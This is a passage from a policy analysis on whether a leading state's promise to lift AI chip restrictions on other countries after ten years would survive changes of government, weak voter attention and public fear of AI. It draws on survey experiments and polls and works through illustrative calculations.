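A promise can also fail because the next government wants something different. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Like the leading state in a sunset bargain, the United States would be promising now how it will act when it is much stronger.

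In theories of signalling, a state's type is the set of aims and other characteristics that outsiders cannot observe. A state can reveal something about its type by doing something costly. Standard models assume the type stays fixed, but new people take office and sitting leaders change their minds. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. Because of it, a signal that is excellent evidence about today's government may be poor evidence about the one in power when the promise falls due.

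In a small model of how a change of government can undermine a promise, one state signals that it will be restrained, and its rival decides whether to start a preventive war. War would bring the rival a loss of c. If the rival waits and the first state becomes aggressive, the rival suffers a larger loss, L. Let x be the chance that a restrained government becomes aggressive in the meantime. The rival's expected loss from waiting is then xL, so it waits only if x is no greater than c/L. If c is 20 and L is 100, the rival can tolerate a 20 percent chance of a change but not a 30 percent chance, however sincere the present government is.

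This calculation assumes that an aggressive government would go ahead despite any penalty its predecessor had arranged. A penalty larger than the most aggressive successor's gain would still deter that successor. Domestic audience costs are unlikely to be that large, particularly because the president who most wants to break the promise may have campaigned against it and would then bear the least blame.

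In the bargain described at the beginning, a beneficiary state needed a better than 40 percent chance of delivery. Suppose a government with the signer's aims would deliver with 90 percent probability, and one with other aims with 20 percent. The beneficiary state should then accept only if the chance of a change in aims is below about 71 percent. If the two probabilities are 70 percent and zero, the limit drops to about 43 percent. For a deal that one American party supports and the other opposes, a reasonable guess is a 50 percent chance of a change over ten years. The chance of delivery is then 55 percent under the first figures, so the beneficiary state should accept, but 35 percent under the more pessimistic ones, so it should refuse.

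In *International Treaty Ratification and Leader Turnover*, Böhmelt (2019) used data on multilateral treaties since the end of the Cold War. He found that ratification became less likely when a new leader who relied on different social groups for support replaced one who had plausibly favored ratification. The result held up in a series of further tests.

A successor government can prevent a treaty's ratification by doing nothing, just as it can prevent chip licences from being granted on an end date. But a state that has signed a treaty without ratifying it has made a weaker commitment, so the risk to a treaty already in force is probably smaller than Böhmelt's result suggests.

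Vignoli and Onderco give the example of Brazil, which signed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons under Michel Temer. Ratification stopped under Jair Bolsonaro and resumed under Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. The United States joined the Paris Agreement under Barack Obama, left under Donald Trump and rejoined under Joe Biden, and Trump announced a second withdrawal in January 2025. A ten-year American promise made in Paris in December 2015 would have come due about eleven months after that announcement.

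Research by Bryan Rooney and a co-author, as summarised by Old Dominion University, found that changes of leader also consistently shift how countries vote in the UN General Assembly, across a wide range of international conditions. UN votes usually have low stakes, so this is better evidence that governments' aims change than that new governments will break high-stakes promises.

Wu, Licht and Wolford found, according to ODU, that when elections or party congresses approach, foreign governments adjust their policies to their best guess about the successor. A beneficiary state would presumably do the same. It might start building data centres if a candidate who had vowed to keep the restriction were leading the polls in the eighth year, and the bargain could collapse well before the end date.

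Patell and Guest suggest that continuing diplomacy helps with type shift, because it refreshes the reassurance. In a sunset bargain, each new president could publicly endorse the end date soon after taking office. The promise would then be that president's own, and voters could blame the president for breaking it. A refusal would also be useful, because it would warn the beneficiary states while they could still respond by ending their restraint. The warning is most useful early, since a president who takes office a few months before the end date can refuse when the beneficiary states have almost nothing left to withhold.

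### How party loyalty affects the penalty

When a president breaks a promise made by a predecessor from the other party, voters have to decide whether to blame the new president. As noted earlier, Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally for an empty threat, which might suggest that party loyalty hardly matters here. *Is There a Trump Effect?* (Evers, Fisher and Schaaf) also varied whether the leader was Trump, Barack Obama or an unnamed president, and found that people punished all three on the same non-partisan basis.

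However, they found that both Trump and Obama lost less support when each said backing down was "in America's interest", and even Democrats who doubted Trump's credibility accepted this justification from him. A president who prolongs an AI restriction could use the same justification without new intelligence or a panel of experts, and it would sound more natural than it does from a president who has just backed down in front of an enemy.

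Party loyalty mattered much more in an experiment on domestic promises. Bonilla (2024), in *The Influence of Partisanship on Assessments of Promise Fulfillment and Accountability*, tested how Americans react when politicians keep or break promises about immigration, which divides the parties, and human trafficking, on which they largely agree. Respondents from the politician's own party distinguished between kept and broken promises, but those from the other party did not. Party made more difference on immigration than on trafficking.

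A Republican president might ignore an end date that a Democrat had promised. Democrats would have the best reason to object, but most of them would already disapprove of the president, and if they respond as Bonilla's subjects did, the breach will not make them disapprove more. Republicans notice when their own politicians break promises, but they may not regard this promise as their party's, so in the worst case the president loses support from neither group.

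Bonilla also found that respondents considered promise-keeping when she asked about accountability, but not when she asked whether they approved of the politician. The audience-cost experiments mostly measure approval. Voters might therefore agree that a president had broken the country's promise and still support that president as much as before.

One set of results concerns military threats and the other domestic policy, so they do not flatly contradict each other. Promised end dates on AI restrictions fall somewhere in between, because the promises are made to foreigners but also affect domestic companies and jobs. If the parties come to disagree about AI as sharply as they do about immigration, Bonilla's results are probably the better guide. If they continue to agree, it may be that no party has a reason to criticize the breach publicly.

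A successor can also change what supporters think of the agreement itself. Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate tested this in surveys they described in Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (2026). In early January 2025, they told some Americans that experts expected the country to leave the Paris Agreement, and told others that it would probably stay or that the outcome was uncertain. The first group supported the agreement less, and the effect was particularly notable among Republicans. After Trump announced the withdrawal, they surveyed some of the same respondents again and found that Republican support for the agreement had dropped by 9.3 percentage points.

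That drop comes from a before-and-after comparison, so other events that winter may have contributed, but the experiment supports the same conclusion. Respondents' underlying beliefs about climate change did not shift meaningfully. Still, a president who calls a predecessor's AI deal a mistake can probably persuade some of the party's voters that the promise was not worth keeping. That would reduce the penalty for breaking the promise just before the president broke it.

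### What a successor does inherit

Parties and states outlast their leaders, so a later government should still bear some of the blame for breaking a promise it inherited. A president from the signer's party cannot easily dismiss the promise as the other side's mistake, and voters angry with a retiring president can punish the party's next candidate. A beneficiary state would therefore be safer with an agreement that both parties in the leading state had publicly supported, since neither could then deny having had a part in it.

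The legal form of a promise also affects whether it outlasts the government that made it. Ratner pointed out that treaties have the force of law in the United States and, at least in theory, bind the country regardless of who is president, whereas less formal agreements are less certain to survive a change of administration. A successor who violates a treaty cannot dismiss it as merely a predecessor's policy. But a treaty, the most durable form of the promise, is also the hardest to obtain, because in the United States it needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present.

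Foreigners may also hold the state responsible for what it did under earlier leaders, as respondents did in the experiments by Renshon and colleagues. If they do, a successor has reason to keep the promise even if voters at home would blame only the leader who signed it. Some international commitments have survived many changes of government.

Another option is a penalty that does not depend on blame. Patell and Guest discuss placing assets in escrow, where a third party holds them and the leading state forfeits them if it breaks its commitment. The state would lose the deposit whether its president had signed the agreement or inherited it, and voters would not need to remember who had promised what. The amount would be hard to set, however. If AI makes the leading state far richer over the ten years, a deposit that looked enormous at the signing could be a small price for keeping its lead.

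## Public attention when the end date arrives

In the earlier example of a ten-year-old promise, one voter in five was assumed to notice the breach. The real share depends on a series of events that may not all happen. Somebody outside the government has to notice that the date has passed and the restriction is still in force. Somebody with a platform, such as an opposition leader, has to object. News organisations have to report the objection prominently enough to reach people who do not follow AI policy. Voters then have to connect the news with the old promise and still care about the breach at the next election.

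### How a broken end date can go unnoticed

Some breaches are much easier to see than others. If a rule expires by law on the end date, a government that wants to keep it has to issue a new one, which journalists can report that day. If companies need a licence for each shipment of chips, officials can keep the restriction in place by leaving applications unanswered. The applicants will notice after a few months, but there may be no single day on which the government clearly broke its promise.

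Chip companies want to sell their chips, so they have a reason to complain if the restrictions continue past the promised end date. But they also need the officials who administer the restrictions to approve their other applications, so they may prefer to lobby quietly. The opposition party can draw public attention to the delay and usually wants to embarrass the president, but it may not expect to win many votes by complaining that foreigners are still waiting for the country's best chips.

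Branislav Slantchev argued that it matters for audience costs whether the media can inform voters independently of what politicians tell them. Philip Potter and Matthew Baum argued that voters need both opposition parties with a reason to expose a leader's failures and media that report what those parties expose. They expected more exposure in countries with several parties than in two-party systems, which would be a disadvantage for a beneficiary state that relies on American voters.

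Even if the news covers the story, anyone under 28 on the end date was too young to vote when the president made the promise, and older voters may never have heard of it. If the end date is in December 2036, voters also have to wait almost two years for the next congressional elections and almost four for the next presidential election.

Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that someone outside the government notices the breach, a 60 percent chance that someone prominent then objects, and a 50 percent chance that the objection becomes national news. The breach then has a 27 percent chance of reaching the national news. If it does, suppose that 40 percent of voters hear about it and connect it with the promise, and that half of those still mind at the next election. On average, k, the share of voters who count, is 0.27 × 0.4 × 0.5, or about 5 percent. These numbers are invented, but even with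 90 percent at all five steps, k would average only 59 percent.

On the first set of numbers, a president who breaks the promise has a 73 percent chance of suffering no political harm and a 27 percent chance that one voter in five still minds at the election. The risk may be somewhat higher, because the steps can happen in a different order. For example, a journalist might notice the date first and ask the opposition for a comment.

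Survey experiments skip all five steps because researchers tell every respondent about both the promise and the breach, then record the reaction within minutes. This is a sensible way to find out whether people mind a broken promise, but it cannot measure how many people would hear about one.

### What voters know about old promises

Research on election pledges better shows what voters notice on their own. In *Citizens' evaluations of the fulfillment of election pledges*, Thomson (2011) used survey data from Ireland to compare what voters believed about specific pledges with what the government had done. The government's performance influenced voters' answers most, but those answers were often more negative than the record justified.

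*Trust and citizens evaluations of promise keeping* (Thomson and Brandenburg, 2018) analysed a British survey from early 2014 about six pledges from the 2010 election. When asked whether the parties had kept their promises, 80 percent of respondents knew that the promise to scrap university tuition fees had not been fulfilled, and 61 percent knew this about the promise to cut net migration below 100,000 a year.

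Those figures probably overstate what people knew. Many voters assume that politicians break their promises, and will say so even about a promise they know nothing about. The government fully kept its promises to scrap identity cards and compulsory retirement ages, yet 40 and 46 percent of respondents, respectively, said it had not kept them at all. The share who were right about migration, 61 percent, is only 15 to 21 points higher. The survey also let people answer "don't know", and for at least one of the promises more than a quarter of respondents gave no usable answer.

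The Liberal Democrats' promise on tuition fees was famous. When the government trebled fees to £9,000 a year, students demonstrated across the country, and the party publicly apologised. A delay in granting chip licences is unlikely to get as much coverage.

A leader deciding whether to keep a promise should consider how much keeping it would change what voters believe. Thomson and Brandenburg's statistical model provides a rough estimate of this effect. Among the least knowledgeable respondents, the chance of believing that the government had at least partly kept a promise was 55 percent if it had and 16 percent if it had not, a difference of 39 points. Among the most knowledgeable, the chances were 71 and 6 percent, a difference of 65 points. Even people who know little about politics therefore respond to what a government does, which is encouraging for a beneficiary state.

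However, these promises were only four years old and covered subjects voters considered most important, such as health and immigration. The survey also described each promise before asking about it, and people recognise a promise from a description more easily than they remember it unprompted. The usual theory of campaign promises assumes that voters know which party promised what, but Duval and Pétry pointed out in *Citizens’ awareness of electoral campaign pledges* that researchers had not tested this assumption.

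Voters are less accurate across a wider range of promises. Pétry, Thomson and colleagues compared voters' judgments of 36 pledges in Canada, Great Britain, Ireland, Portugal, Sweden and the United States with the record, and found that the judgments matched it 62 percent of the time on average. If the choice was between "kept" and "broken", guessing would have been right half the time.

### How long a reaction lasts

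Voters who are annoyed in early 2037 also have to stay annoyed until an election. Coppock (2017) measured how quickly such reactions fade in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*. In 18 experiments, people read or watched something that might change their opinions, then answered questions immediately and again about ten days later. On average, 44 percent of the original effect remained.

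The effects of new information lasted longer than the effects of reframing a familiar issue. Presenting gun control as a matter of either public safety or individual rights changed people's answers at first, but the effect had vanished ten days later. When people read research findings on whether capital punishment deters crime, 93 percent of the effect remained. In a month-long experiment with newspaper opinion pieces, about 52 percent of the effect remained after ten days and 50 percent after thirty, so it seems to have dropped quickly and then levelled off.

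News of a broken promise is information, so its effect might last fairly well. If half the effect survived, the 16-point penalty for an empty threat would shrink to 8 points and the 12-point penalty for backing in to 6. These figures are only a rough guide, since thirty days is far short of two years. Coppock also excluded hypothetical scenarios when choosing several of the experiments, because asking about an invented candidate ten days later makes little sense without describing the candidate again. Audience-cost experiments also use invented scenarios, so it is unclear how quickly their effects would fade.

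Some voters remember a broken promise for decades. Thomson and Schneider interviewed French voters for *Promises Made, Promises Kept?* (2026) who had backed the Socialists before their government's U-turn in the early 1980s. Many still described the reversal as a loss of trust that had shaped their view of mainstream parties ever since. But these people had supported the government that let them down, whereas few American voters will choose a president because of a promise to give foreigners access to chips ten years later.

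### The comparison with climate targets

A national climate target is probably the closest existing parallel to a promised end date on AI restrictions, because a government announces it years ahead and a later government has to meet it. In three experiments, Casler and colleagues found that Americans disapprove of a president who misses such a target, and measured the size of the effect.

In the experiment with the largest effect, 1,232 people judged a fictional "President Smith", whose policies would either meet or miss a target of cutting emissions by 65 percent by 2035. Approval was 0.45 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the policies would miss the target.

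In the story, Smith also took office after the country made the pledge, so respondents knew that Smith had inherited it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that voters hold successors at least partly responsible, and that b, the sitting leader's share of the blame, can be well above zero. It does not give a value for b, because the researchers did not compare Smith with a president who had made the pledge personally.

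The 0.45 gap is a poor guide to the penalty for a broken AI promise, though, because a president who is going to miss a climate target also has weak climate policies, which many respondents would have disliked anyway. In the third experiment, which held the policies constant, some of the roughly 2,000 respondents read that independent monitors thought the country much more likely to reach its target. Their approval was only 0.037 higher, about a twelfth of the 0.45 gap.

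That smaller figure may understate the political penalty for breaking a promise. All the respondents knew about the target and could guess that the policies would help. The researchers also measured how much voters reward success, and voters may react more strongly to failure. *Asymmetric Accountability* reports that, in two online experiments with 13,000 and 10,000 respondents, broken pledges often affected people's view of a government more than fulfilled ones did. Still, much of the disapproval of President Smith probably came from people who wanted stronger climate policy. A beneficiary state would need voters to object to the broken promise itself, since many of them may be happy with the restriction.

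The remaining experiment, in which 2,013 people chose between imaginary presidential candidates, supports the same conclusion. Candidates who said they would not meet the climate target lost 6 points of vote share on average. They lost 13 points among Democrats but did slightly better than their opponents among Republicans. One party's voters supported the climate target, and it is not obvious that either party's voters would feel as strongly about foreigners' access to AI.

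Casler and colleagues assumed that voters can find out about a country's progress, which is reasonable for climate change because independent organisations track emissions and television covers the subject heavily. On CNN, Fox News and MSNBC, the number of 15-second clips mentioning climate change rose from 4,980 in 2010 to 14,566 in 2019. An AI agreement would need similar monitors to tell the public whether foreign companies were getting their chips.

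Even good monitoring may leave voters unsure. In the third experiment, the researchers asked respondents whether they had enough information to judge if the country would meet its target. The average answer was about 0.32 out of 1 among those who had read only about the policies and 0.39 among those who had also read the monitors' assessment. *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy* (2026) lists making climate targets more transparent and accountable among the problems that remain.

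### Why foreign losers raise less alarm

British students could demonstrate against higher tuition fees and vote against the government at the next election. When a leading state keeps a tiered restriction past its end date, those who lose are engineers, companies and officials in other countries, who have no vote in that state and no representative in its legislature. They need allies there, perhaps a chipmaker that wants their business or a university with research partners abroad, and those allies may have other priorities.

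The beneficiary states might not complain loudly either. Each of the twenty states in the hypothetical bargain would prefer that the others protest, because the government that protests most may be the last to get its licences. The leading state could offer early access to the two or three most influential states, which would weaken the campaign by the rest. A small state that depends on the leading state for trade or defence has even more reason to be careful.

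If the beneficiary states wait eight months before protesting, the end date is no longer news. Journalists then have to explain a promise from ten years ago and a deadline from last year before they can explain why the states are protesting. Waiting may still look sensible at first, because the leading state's officials will probably say that the licences are on their way, and a public row could slow them down.

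### Reasons to expect more attention

There are also good reasons to think people would notice a missed end date. AI is already a prominent political issue, and the American and Chinese presidents discussed it at three meetings in 2026. If AI affects most people's work by 2036, editors will be far more interested in a broken promise about it than in an overdue clause of a fisheries agreement.

A fixed date makes the story easy for journalists to tell. Casler and colleagues examined about 95,000 television clips on climate change and found that those mentioning the Paris Agreement were 10 percentage points more likely to contain words such as "target", "fail" or "promise". The difference arises partly because it is hard to discuss the agreement without mentioning targets, but it also suggests that a clear commitment gives journalists a simple way to judge a government.

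In experiments, Thomson and Schneider found that politicians lose more support for breaking a precise pledge than for breaking a vague one. Ntounias, Schneider and Thomson explain in *Campaign Promises, Political Ambiguity, and Globalization* that an ambiguous statement is compatible with many later policies, so voters are unlikely to think a politician has broken it. A promise to lift a restriction on 1 December 2036 does not allow that range of policies.

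Thomson and Schneider also found that American respondents punished a politician for breaking a clear promise even after reading about international constraints that had made it hard to keep. This is more encouraging for beneficiary states than Levy and colleagues' finding that new information and expert support removed the penalty. But the excuses differ, because a politician who blames international constraints admits to having promised too much, while a president who cites new evidence of danger may seem to be acting responsibly.

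Leaders can survive a missed date even when the press reports it. An Irish government promised to end hospital waiting lists permanently by the end of 2004. At that point, 43 percent of public patients were waiting between six and twelve months for surgery, according to Magill's *Broken promises despite the spin*. The article listed this among several broken promises but noted that commentators still expected Bertie Ahern to be the next prime minister. Ahern stayed in office after the 2007 election, although long waits for surgery affected Irish voters directly.

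Beneficiary states have ten years before the end date, which they could use to make a breach harder to miss. If they agreed in advance to protest together, none of them would have to risk its own licences by speaking first. They could also ask for the original agreement to require an independent body to announce, on the end date, whether the leading state has lifted the restriction. Journalists would then have an event to report even if the licensing office had done nothing. Coppock's results suggest that some of the effect of newspaper articles lasts at least a month, so the states should probably save part of their publicity for the weeks before an election.

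This preparation matters because people who are interested in AI may not be interested in one clause of an agreement. In 2036, the end date will compete for attention with other news about AI, and there will be more of that news if AI has become more important. Someone could read about AI every day and learn a lot about its dangers without ever hearing about the promised end date.

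## When voters prefer the restriction to the promise

The leading state's president could benefit politically from keeping a restriction past its promised end date if voters like the restriction more than they dislike the breach. This could happen even if a monitor announces the breach, the news covers it for a week, and most voters understand what their country promised.

Snyder and Borghard's cases suggest that V, the approval a leader gains by keeping the restriction, could be large, but the 10 points in the earlier example were a guess. A better estimate depends on how much people mind a broken agreement when they like the policy that breaks it, and on how many people would like keeping the restriction. An experiment on trade helps with the first question. Evidence on the second has to come from opinion polls, most of which asked about other issues.

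### How much people mind when they like the policy

Chaudoin (2014), in *Promises or Policies?*, tried to separate voters' dislike of inconsistency from their dislike of a policy. His 2012 working paper of the same title gives the full design and figures. He recruited about 3,500 Americans, with an average age of about 32, through Mechanical Turk and surveyed most of them in May and June 2012.

Respondents read about Arena Inc., a fictional American company that made metal brackets for construction. A European company began selling similar brackets for less, and the president had to decide whether to restrict imports. Everyone read that Arena would have to lay off workers if builders bought the foreign brackets. Chaudoin then gave some respondents a randomly assigned argument against restrictions. One argument was that restrictions would violate free trade agreements with Europe, which would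 sue at the World Trade Organization. Another was that more expensive brackets would put construction workers out of work. A placebo argument was only that the costs would outweigh the benefits. The president then imposed the restrictions, and respondents said whether they approved.

Approval was 68.8 percent among people who read no opposing argument and 58.0 percent among those who read about the broken agreements. Chance is very unlikely to explain that 10.8-point drop. The warning about construction jobs barely changed approval, and the placebo lowered it by about 4 points, which could be due to chance.

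Later in the survey, after some unrelated questions, Chaudoin asked whether the government should encourage or discourage international trade. The table divides respondents by their answers. Its last column gives the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed by chance if the broken agreements had no effect.

| View of international trade | Approval, no opposing argument | Approval, agreements broken | Difference | Probability by chance |
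|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage it | 57.6% | 52.4% | −5.2 | 0.31 |
| No opinion | 73.5% | 59.5% | −14.0 | 0.06 |
| Discourage it | 95.2% | 88.9% | −6.3 | 0.21 |

Chaudoin concluded that only people with no opinion on trade reacted to the broken agreements. Free traders already had a reason to dislike the restrictions, so the breach just gave them another. Protectionists had a reason to like the restrictions, which the breach did not outweigh.

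The evidence for this conclusion is thin. Even the 14-point drop narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level, and it comes from 162 people. The drop was 8 or 9 points larger among people with no opinion than among the others, but with groups this small, the margin of error on that gap is about 18 points either way. Protectionists may have minded the breach as much as anyone. Nearly all of them approved of the president to begin with, and a measure that counts only approval or disapproval would miss people who went from approving strongly to approving mildly.

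A follow-up survey that July had a similar result. Chaudoin asked half the respondents leading questions that linked trade to unemployment, so they would have jobs in mind when they read about the brackets. News of the broken agreements lowered approval by 2.4 points in that half and by 9.9 points in the other. Each comparison group had only about 115 people, so this difference could also be due to chance.

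None of the groups rewarded the president for breaking the agreements, so any gain from a breach has to come from the policy itself. Chaudoin did not measure that gain directly, because all his respondents judged a president who restricted imports. But 89 percent of protectionists approved of that president even after learning about the broken agreements. It is hard to imagine that a president who honoured the agreements and allowed the imports would have matched that approval among people who want less trade.

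Chaudoin also described a case from Kenya, which ratified the treaty behind the International Criminal Court in 2005. After the violence surrounding the 2007 election, the court pursued six Kenyan politicians from both sides. In a January 2012 poll, 82 percent of people in the western Nyanza region were happy about this, but only 44 percent were in the Central region, and support was generally lower where the accused politicians were popular. Chaudoin thought it highly likely that people were judging the court by whom it had accused, regardless of what Kenya had promised.

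People without an opinion are the obvious target for a beneficiary state's campaign, but they may not stay persuaded. The placebo argument, which gave no reason, lowered their approval by 7.6 points, and Chaudoin could not statistically distinguish this effect from that of the broken agreements. They may simply respond to whatever they heard last, which could be the president's argument for keeping the restriction.

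Another follow-up survey, of about 500 people, tested why voters object to a breach. Some read that the restrictions would go back on America's word, some that Europe would retaliate against American products, and some that the World Trade Organization's court would rule the restrictions illegal. Each argument lowered approval by roughly 10 to 12 points, retaliation the most and the broken promise the least. Europe is large enough to hurt American exporters, but a small beneficiary state probably is not. A small state could still ask for the agreement to name a court or panel to rule on breaches, which would at least give voters a legal reason to object.

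### Promises made to rivals

Patell and Guest doubted that American voters would want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the breach appeared to benefit the United States. They were discussing a promise not to threaten another country's survival, and suggested that making it credible might need penalties much larger than typical audience costs. Withholding chips from a rival past a promised end date is a much milder act, but it too would break a promise to a foreign adversary and appear to benefit the United States.

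They presented this as a doubt and cited no surveys for it, but Chaudoin's design gives it some indirect support. He made the foreign bracket company European because he worried that people's views of a more politically charged trading partner, such as China, would influence their answers. The 10.8-point penalty therefore applies to breaking an agreement with a friendly partner. Nobody knows how much of it would remain if the injured party were China.

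The twenty states in the hypothetical bargain need not be rivals. Few American voters regard Kenya or Chile as a threat, so a president who kept chips from them could not easily claim to be denying an enemy an advantage. But the president could still argue that AI is dangerous and that fewer countries should have the most powerful systems. How well voters received that argument would depend on how frightened they were of AI.

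### How worried Americans are about AI

American voters are fairly worried about the pace of AI development at the moment. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes a poll of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, in which 64 percent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and only 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 percent thought it was developing too quickly, as did 54 percent of Republicans. AP-NORC is a joint polling centre of the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago.

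The poll also asked what the government's priorities should be. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting American workers. About half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

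Other polls found similar views. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September 2026, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, although the public wanted to slow AI development, not stop it. In December 2025, eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead.

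If the restriction is a ceiling on every country's training runs, these polls are a reason to doubt that the end date will hold. Lifting the ceiling would let American companies build more powerful systems, which is roughly what the worried majority does not want. A president who kept the ceiling for another two years would give voters the slower pace they asked for, so V would probably be large.

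Voters might not believe the president's reasons, though. In the AP-NORC poll, 31 percent approved of Trump's handling of AI, and 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job with it. A president with ratings like that might struggle to convince people that the danger justified breaking a promise, although voters who already fear AI need little convincing.

### Fear of AI and support for keeping foreigners out

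A tiered restriction is different because it leaves the leading state's own companies free to keep developing AI. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast in America gains nothing obvious from a rule that stops Brazil from buying chips. They might want the rule anyway, because a dangerous system is dangerous wherever it is built, or they might suspect that it mostly protects the same American companies that frighten them. The AP-NORC questions don't let us tell which of these views people hold.

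National advantage is another reason to keep foreigners out, and it appeals to somewhat different voters. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults that June, 43 percent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and another 34 percent called it somewhat important. Fifty-four percent of Republicans rated it extremely or very important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats, who were more likely to think that AI was moving too fast. A tiered restriction could therefore be popular in both parties for different reasons, but it could also disappoint both if Democrats saw it as a favour to AI companies and Republicans saw it as lost sales.

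People who care little about competing with China may still oppose selling it chips, because they don't want a government they distrust to have powerful technology. In a May 2026 poll reported in OPB's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (2026), seven in ten Americans wanted to prohibit US companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China. The same people mostly opposed higher tariffs on Chinese goods, so this was not general hostility to trade.

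In an AI Policy Institute poll, a majority of likely voters supported each of three chip bills before Congress (*Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds*). The most popular, with 66 percent in favour and 13 percent opposed, was the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress more oversight of advanced chip exports to "countries of concern". The institute is an advocacy group, and its descriptions of the bills mentioned security checks and oversight, which are easy to like.

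Support looks much weaker when the question is more neutral. Verasight's *China tech-access restrictions leave many Americans undecided* (2025) reports an April 2025 survey that asked 1,000 adults whether they approved of foreign policies that restrict China's access to critical technologies such as AI. Forty percent approved, 17 percent disapproved, and 44 percent did neither. If Chaudoin is right about people with no opinion, a leader who broke the promise would lose the most support in that last group.

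All of these questions concerned China, and none mentioned a promise. The evidence is thinner for poorer or friendlier countries. Researchers do not appear to have run an experiment on whether Americans would share advanced AI with a rival or with a poorer state. The closest evidence may be a question about nuclear power in a July 2026 poll for *The Economist* (YouGov 2026). Only 31 percent of Americans approved of helping Saudi Arabia develop civilian nuclear energy, and 44 percent disapproved. Saudi Arabia is a long-standing American partner, so Americans' caution is not limited to rivals. But 69 percent were concerned about the country possessing nuclear weapons, and a request to buy chips may not arouse the same suspicion.

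Some polls make Americans look more generous. In one survey, 65 percent supported joining forces with China on innovation "that benefits both countries and the world", according to the state-run newspaper China Daily (2026), which was reporting on a write-up by two researchers at the Council on Foreign Relations. But few people would object to technology that benefits the world, and the question left out the possibility that China might catch up as a result.

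Pew also found that 51 percent of Americans expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, while 7 percent expect AI to narrow it. A beneficiary state could be wrong to read this as sympathy, because Pew asked what people expected to happen. Someone can expect the gap to widen without minding, or without wanting to give up anything to prevent it.

The Change Research result suggests that voters don't value America's lead very highly, because they were willing to give it up in return for stricter safety rules. But honouring an end date would give them a smaller lead and looser rules, so the result doesn't show that they would support it.

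### Whether the penalty would change sign

A rough calculation shows how much depends on which poll is most accurate. It uses Chaudoin's noisy figures and assumes that everyone notices the breach. It treats people who approve of restricting China's access to technology like his protectionists, and people who disapprove like his free traders.

With Verasight's proportions, the average penalty for the broken promise, P, is

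0.40 × 6.3 + 0.17 × 5.2 + 0.44 × 14.0 ≈ 9.6 points.

We can estimate V by assuming that a president's approval is 95 percent among people who like a policy and 58 percent among those who dislike it. Chaudoin's protectionists and free traders gave the import restrictions roughly these ratings when they read no opposing argument. Keeping the restriction then raises approval by 37 points among the 40 percent who favour it and lowers approval by the same amount among the 17 percent who oppose it. People in the middle do not care, so V is 37 × (0.40 − 0.17), or about 8.5 points.

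A president who personally made the promise would lose about 1 point overall by breaking it. A successor who bears half the blame would lose 4.8 points for the breach but gain 8.5 for the policy, ending up nearly 4 points more popular.

With the AI Policy Institute's figures for the AI OVERWATCH Act, P falls to 7.8 points because fewer people are undecided, and V rises to nearly 20. Even the president who made the promise would then gain about 12 points by breaking it.

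The penalty is therefore most likely to turn into a reward where opinion is lopsided and few people are undecided. The calculation does not show that this would happen with AI restrictions. People who support an "oversight" bill in a poll may not care enough about it to change their view of a president by 37 points. The calculation also assumes that Americans would view every beneficiary as they view China. If they were evenly divided about keeping chips from Kenya, V would be zero, and a president would lose support by breaking the promise.

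### The question a survey should ask

Pollsters could get closer to the answer with a single question. They could tell respondents that the United States promised ten years ago to lift limits on other countries' access to advanced AI chips, that those countries kept their side of the bargain, and that the limits are due to end this month. They could then ask whether the government should lift the limits on time or keep them.

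An experiment could measure P and V separately. Researchers would randomly vary whether the story mentions a promise and whether the president lifts or keeps the restriction, which makes four versions. In the two versions without a promise, the difference in approval between keeping and lifting the restriction is V. Among presidents who keep the restriction, the difference in approval between those who broke a promise and those who had none to break is P. Comparing the two versions with a promise would show whether the president gains or loses approval by breaking it, which is what a beneficiary state most needs to know.

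That last comparison matters because a promise could make lifting the restriction more popular, as well as making it less popular to keep, and P and V might miss the first effect. Voters who would never have chosen to sell chips abroad might still credit a president for keeping the country's word. Most audience-cost experiments would not detect this because they compare leaders who ended up with the same policy.

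The researchers should also vary the country that benefits, including at least one rival, one ally and one poor country that is neither. They should ask respondents how worried they are about AI before telling them the story. If worried people were no more eager than others to keep the restriction, fear of AI would not be a reason to expect a broken promise. To detect a 5-point difference reliably, each version would need about 1,600 people for each country, roughly twenty times as many as in Chaudoin's groups with no opinion on trade. Four versions and three countries would require about 19,000 people, which would be expensive but possible. A team with less money could use one country and settle for detecting only larger differences.

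### How opinion might change by the end date

Even a perfect survey in 2026 may not show what voters will think when a restriction is due to end, because views of AI have been changing quickly. In March 2026, 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in less than a year, according to a Quinnipiac University poll covered in Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share who said they were angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026.

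Public opinion on AI has moved in both directions. Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose for two years, then fell from 31 percent to 27. A decade without a serious accident could make the restriction seem outdated, and a bad accident a month before the end date could make lifting it very hard for any president.

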